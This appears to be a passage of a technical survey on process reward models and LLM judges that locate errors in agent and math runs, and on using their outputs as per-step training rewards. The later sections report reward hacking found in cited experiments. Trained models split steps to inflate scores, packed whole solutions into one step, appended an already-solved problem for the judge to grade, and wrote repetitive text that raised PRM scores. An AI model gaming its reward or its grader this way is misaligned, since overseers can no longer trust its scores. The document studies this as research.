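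The methods also tend to succeed on different runs. On the 200-run sample, with each of four models, RCTA found the labelled step in 23 to 35 runs where the other five methods all missed it, and at least one of the others found it in 27 to 40 runs where RCTA missed it. Choosing the right method for each run would therefore find many more steps than using any single method, but nobody has shown how to choose. In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the six methods found the labelled step with any of the four models. A second annotator might also have chosen a different step in some of those runs.

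## What localization accuracy means for per-step rewards

A wrong answer from a judge wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, but a trainer who turns the judge's answers into rewards applies them to thousands of runs without checking each one. RCTA's 24% accuracy on LongRCA Bench could be good enough for training or useless, depending on which steps the judge picks when it is wrong.

### From a located error to a reward

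Reinforcement learning changes a model so that steps followed by a high reward become more likely. For a run of $T$ steps, the usual update has the form

$$\text{change to the model} \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to step $a_t$ after everything before it, and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ that raises this probability fastest. The *advantage* $A_t$ sets how large the update is and whether it raises or lowers the probability. With an outcome reward, every step gets the same advantage, the result of the run minus an average. In the invented travel-spending run, the update would discourage the wrong currency note at step 4 and the sensible repair at step 3 equally. Training can distinguish the two over many runs, because repairs also occur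 in successful runs, but this takes a lot of data. Researchers call the problem of telling such steps apart *credit assignment*.

Outcome rewards can also carry no information. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts fail, each one is exactly average. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight times in a row with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that, before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection. One pass through the training data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

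In these cases, the trainer can use a located error to set per-step rewards. The simplest rule gives the named step a reward of −1 and every other step 0. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of that score as the reward, so a step that is surely right gets 0 and a doubtful one gets a negative reward.

A model can locate an error correctly and still give its largest penalty to a different step. The six invented scores from the discussion of PRMs were 0.96, 0.88, 0.41, 0.62, 0.93 and 0.15. If we read these as conditional probabilities, step 3 is the most likely first error. But if each step's reward is the logarithm of its score, step 3 gets −0.89 and step 6 gets −1.90, about twice the penalty.

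### Penalties on sound steps

Take a judge that grades every step, in runs where 5% of the steps are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong steps (its recall) and passes 95% of the sound ones (its specificity). In 1,000 steps it penalises 40 of the 50 wrong steps and about 47 of the 950 sound ones, so only 46% of its penalties are deserved. With $w$ for the share of wrong steps, $h$ for recall and $e$ for the share of sound steps flagged,

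$$\text{share of penalties deserved} = \frac{w\,h}{w\,h + (1-w)\,e}$$

If only the decisive step of a 150-step run counts as wrong, 10% of the same judge's penalties fall on wrong steps. If 5% of steps are wrong, the judge can penalize at most about one in 210 correct steps for 90% of its penalties to fall on wrong ones.

Even with these figures, the average wrong step gets a penalty of 0.80 and the average sound step one of 0.05, a ratio of 16. If the false alarms fall at random, training still moves the model in the right direction and only needs more data. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper, flipping a share $\eta$ of the step labels at random shrinks the signal per step to $(1-2\eta)^2$ of its original size. With 10% of labels flipped, 64% of the signal is left, so training needs about 1.6 times as many runs. By the same reasoning, the judge above leaves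 $(0.80-0.05)^2 = 56\%$ of the signal, so training needs about 1.8 times as many.

The same paper claims that, compared with a reward at the end, step rewards reduce the number of runs needed by a factor that grows like $n/\ln n$ for $n$ steps. For 50 steps, that would be about 13 if the constant factor is one. The measured reduction was a factor of 4.8, which is between the paper's predictions for perfect and for noisy labels. If this is right, even quite noisy step labels are worth having, as long as the noise is random.

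GPT-5.5's published rates on the 600 coding runs in Traverse, a benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, show what a real judge's penalties would look like if the trainer penalised whichever step the judge named.

| Where the penalty would fall | Penalties |
|---|---|
| On the labelled first mistake | 67 |
| Within three steps of it | 82 |
| Elsewhere in a run with a mistake | 102 |
| In a run without a mistake | 161 |

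Only 16% of the 412 penalties would hit the labelled step. The largest group would fall on runs where the annotators found nothing wrong.

### Misses that scatter and misses that pile up

Now take a judge that names one step in each failed run. It picks the decisive step of a 50-step run 27% of the time, about as often as the best judge did on Traverse's coding runs. If its misses scatter evenly over the other 49 steps, each of those gets a penalty in 1.5% of runs. With $a$ for exact accuracy, the decisive step receives

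$$\frac{a\,(T-1)}{1-a} = \frac{0.27 \times 49}{0.73} \approx 18$$

times the average penalty of any other step, although 73% of all penalties are misplaced. If the same situation came up repeatedly, the gap between the decisive step and any particular other step would exceed two standard errors after about 14 runs.

Suppose instead that 40% of the penalties fall on one recurring symptom, such as a retry after a failed command. The decisive step still gets 27%, and the remaining 33% scatter over the other 48 steps. The symptom then receives 1.5 times the penalty of the cause. Random misplacement averages out over many runs, but more data makes this systematic misplacement worse, because after about 155 runs the trainer could be fairly confident that the symptom deserves the larger penalty.

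The imbalance is larger when causes vary more than symptoms do, because a model learns about kinds of action rather than step numbers. If ten kinds of mistake are equally common and all end in the same failed command, 1,000 failed runs produce 27 penalties for each kind of mistake and 400 for the failed command.

In the invented run, the symptom is the planner's request for a confirmation at step 9. An agent penalized mostly at that step learns to stop asking for confirmations. The wrong total would then stay in the finance system, and the next judge would have no error message to use as evidence.

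Trainers often credit a step with its own reward plus all later ones, because early steps affect later ones. If the cause is at step 20 and the symptom at step 35, a penalty on the symptom also reaches the cause, so the cause receives a penalty in 87% of runs and the symptom in 50%. But the 19 sound steps before the cause also receive one in 87% to 100% of runs. Locating the error helps only by keeping the penalty off steps after the named one, and if the judge names a step before the cause, the cause receives no penalty either.

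Several results suggest that real judges' misses are partly systematic. On the trip-planning runs in LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the responsible role less often than random guessing would, so it must have consistently blamed the wrong roles. In the failures behind Traverse, the most common mistakes were mostly consequences of earlier ones, so a judge that tends to pick them would keep penalising effects rather than their causes.

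*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), by a different team with the same first author as the Traverse paper, measured the accuracy of step checks directly in math. A model checked each step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdict was used. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, a single check agreed with their labels 76% of the time and the majority verdict 89%. If the 16 checks had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting removed the random errors but not those the checks shared, though some of the remaining 11% may be mistakes in the human labels.

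Labels made by rerunning a solution from each step have a built-in bias of this kind because they reward wrong steps that the model later corrects, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates. A model that regularly makes and then corrects the same mistake would therefore be rewarded for the mistake every time.

### Choosing among finished runs

A less demanding use of step scores is to choose among several attempts at the same task. The judge scores the agent's finished attempts, and the developer keeps the best one. Nobody retrains the agent, so it can't learn to exploit the judge.

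Fan and colleagues tested rules for choosing among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA research questions. One rule takes the first attempt that the judge considers successful. Two others take the attempt with the most correct steps or the highest proportion of correct steps. The two-stage rule uses the judge's verdict to narrow down the attempts, then uses the step scores to choose among those that remain.

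| Judge | Verdict only | Number of correct steps | Share of correct steps | Verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 37.7% | 41.5% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 47.2% | 37.7% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 49.1% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

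Adding step scores to the verdict improved results with all five judges, and the best result rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. Step scores alone beat the verdict only with the two Qwen judges, which were the worst at judging whole runs. For comparison, the most common answer was right for 49.1% of questions, and at least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4%.

The gains are small in absolute terms. All the percentages are multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions and the rise to 64.2% is four more correct answers. Even if the step scores corrected four answers and made none worse, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. The verdict-only rule is also a weak baseline, since it picks the first approved attempt.

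The labelling rule also affects the score. Fan and colleagues normally have judges mark every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong, but they repeated the test with each step judged independently. The score with the reasoning DeepSeek judge fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, below its result with no step scores. Gemini's fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek's without reasoning rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Counting inherited errors makes the score reflect how much of a run went wrong, which is useful for comparing runs. But a trainer who penalised the same steps would also penalise correct reasoning, such as adding wrong numbers correctly.

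The best way to combine step scores into one number also depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team found that PRMs trained on human or judge labels chose answers better with the product or the minimum of their step scores. PRMs trained on reruns did better with the last score alone, because each of their scores estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

Scout, the small verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on step labels, also helps choose among an agent's attempts at a task. With a single attempt, agents solved 81.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, 75.6% of the SWE-bench tasks and 50.1% of the BixBench tasks. When Scout picked the best of several attempts, these shares rose to 90.2%, 78.0% and 53.2%. These gains come from a score for each whole attempt. A verifier could mark a correct step as the mistake in every bad attempt and still rank the bad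 attempts below the good ones, so the result doesn't show that penalizing the marked steps would improve an agent.

### Training against step scores

DeepSeek-AI tried rewarding steps with PRMs early on, but listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly on whether its final answers were right. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Training against a PRM also led to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its reward without getting better at the task. The company considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers but of limited value in large-scale reinforcement learning. It published no measurements of these attempts, so its account is a judgement from experience that readers can't check.

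Zhang and colleagues, who proposed conditional reward modeling, published a controlled comparison later in 2025. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter math model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with different rewards and tested it on six sets of competition and university problems.

| Reward | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 16.6% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
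| Ordinary PRM only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| Conditional reward model only | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |
| Conditional reward model and final answer | 80.4% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 26.6% | 33.3% | 72.5% |

The ordinary PRM did worse than the answer check on all six sets. Its reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the model's solutions became long and highly repetitive. The conditional model beat the answer check on all six, but by small margins on the larger sets, such as 8 problems out of 500 on MATH500. Its 13-point lead on AIME 2024 is four problems, since each AIME set has 30.

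Both reward models were trained on the same Math-Shepherd data, whose labels come from reruns. Training can therefore go well or badly with the same noisy labels, depending on how the trainer turns them into rewards. The sign of the reward is one likely reason. If each approved step earns a positive reward, a model can raise its total by adding steps. The conditional model's reward is $r_t = \log(1-h(t))$, where $h(t)$ is the chance that step $t$ is where the reasoning goes wrong. This reward is never above zero, so adding steps cannot raise the total.

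The paper also appeals to a theorem about *potential-based shaping*, which says that adding certain step rewards to an existing reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The theorem doesn't protect the training without an answer check. There the step rewards are the only reward, and they add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S(T)$$

where $S(T)$ is the reward model's own estimate that the whole solution is right. The model being trained is therefore maximising that estimate, errors included.

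### A good locator as a bad reward

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is one of the better PRMs on ProcessBench and does best on the benchmark's grade-school problems. They multiplied its step scores into one reward and tried this with two sizes of Qwen model. They also tried their own method, VeriGate, which uses the PRM only on problems where every attempt failed and relies on the answer check for the rest. VeriGate gives each step the sum of the scores from that step onwards, relative to the average for the problem.

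| Reward | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: MATH-500 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH-500 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 92.3% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| PRM product only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% |
| PRM product where all attempts failed | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | – | – | – |
| VeriGate's step rewards everywhere | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | – | – | – |
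| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 92.3% | 62.3% | 45.8% |

Using the PRM as the sole reward cut the small model's accuracy on grade-school problems by more than half, even though the PRM locates errors best on that kind of problem. The same PRM made almost no difference with the 7B model. A localization score is a property of the PRM alone, so it can't predict both results.

Restricting the PRM to the hopeless problems removed the damage, however its scores were used in the reward. The benefit beyond that is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12% over the answer check. The 7B model's largest relative gain is 50% on AIME, where it went from two correct problems to three. Without that one extra correct answer, its average gain would be about 3.5%. Averaged over six test sets, VeriGate raises accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with the small model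 and 1.6 with the larger one.

VeriGate also provably ignores some forms of reward hacking. If the model finds a style that raises or stretches all the PRM's scores for a problem in the same way, the comparison with the average cancels the change, but a trick that only some attempts use would still increase their reward.

### Using the judge's verdict, its steps, or both

Rahman and colleagues tested two ScalePRM models as rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One marks each step right or wrong and then gives a verdict on the solution. The other also writes out its reasons. The model without reasons locates errors slightly better, scoring 67.5 on ProcessBench against 65.7. But Qwen averaged 44.1% accuracy across six test sets after training with it, against 47.4% with the model that writes reasons. Training on the true final answers gave 43.9%. The 1.8-point gap on ProcessBench is small,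 but choosing between these two models by localization score would have selected the worse reward.

In that comparison, the reward was only the final verdict, so every step got the same reward or penalty. The researchers then tried using the step marks as well. Their best formula, *selective advantage*, rewards or penalizes steps according to the verdict, but only those whose marks agree with it.

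| | Step marked right | Step marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solution better than the group's average | Reward | No change |
| Solution worse than the average | No change | Penalty |

A sound step wrongly flagged in a good solution then loses its reward but isn't penalised. Averaged over three test sets, this formula reached 44.0%, against 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the answer check. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems, and each of those problems moves the average by 1.1 points, so the 2.9-point lead over the verdict alone can come from fewer than three problems. The averages also don't match the paper's main table, which implies 45.1% for the verdict alone, so they are useful only for comparing the formulas with each other.

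The worst formula blended the verdict $y$ (1 or 0) with the share of the $n$ steps that the judge marked right, $k$ of them:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The model learned to cut simple operations into many small steps. A wrong solution with five steps, one of them marked wrong, earns 0.32. Splitting the four sound steps into 19 raises that to 0.38 without correcting anything. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put whole solutions into a single step. Before the researchers enforced a strict format, the model learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the judge graded that one instead.

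There is another reason to be cautious about gains on this family of models. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models don't. A control experiment for ScalePRM rewarded solutions by coin toss, and accuracy stayed at its starting level of 29.7%, which makes ScalePRM's gains more credible. The control doesn't settle whether the conditional reward model's gains depend on correct rewards, because another team tested that model on the same family with different training data.

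All of these experiments trained models on math, where solutions are short and a program can check the final answer. The case for per-step rewards should be stronger for agents, since a single result after 150 steps gives very little information about any one step. But judges locate errors much less accurately in agent runs, and an agent has more ways to look good to a judge than a model solving equations does. The math results favour using per-step rewards to refine a trusted outcome check, but give little support for replacing it.

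### What a test would have to report

With an exact step accuracy of 27%, the penalty on the step that caused the failure could be 18 times as large as the penalty on any other step, or it could be smaller than the penalty on a symptom. Telling these cases apart requires two pieces of information that are missing from most published tests.

A trainer needs to know the per-step rate of false alarms on correct runs as long as those in training. Who&When and LongRCA Bench can't provide it, because every run in them failed. ProcessBench reports how often a model finds no error in a correct solution, so a trainer can estimate the rate for short solutions. The trainer also needs an estimate of the share of training runs that will be correct, because it affects how many of the penalties are deserved.

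The other is which kinds of step the judge wrongly blames. The average distance from the label doesn't show this, because a judge that always blames the retry can be as close to the label as one that errs at random. A useful report would sort steps by kind (a failed command, a retry, a check, a handover to another agent) and give the share of sound steps of each kind that the judge penalises. The trainer could compare the highest of these shares with the share of true causes that the judge finds. In the example with the recurring symptom, the figures would be 40% and 27%, and the trainer would know not to use the judge. Traverse already has most of the data such a report needs, since it labels every step of its coding and command-line runs and sorts the mistakes into families.

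A test measures the judge only on the runs it includes, and training changes the runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can predict well on one distribution of answers and fail on the answers that training produces. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that localization tests don't examine how a process reward model behaves on solutions that another model builds to score well.

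A model trained against a PRM can earn much higher scores from it than the model's accuracy warrants, as Agrawal and colleagues found on a set of hard problems. Solutions from the model they trained on the PRM's product earned an average score of 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from a different one, Math-Shepherd's, but only 1.7% of the answers were right. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs, and 1.6% of them were right. A test would catch this problem only if it evaluated the PRM again on solutions written after training against it.
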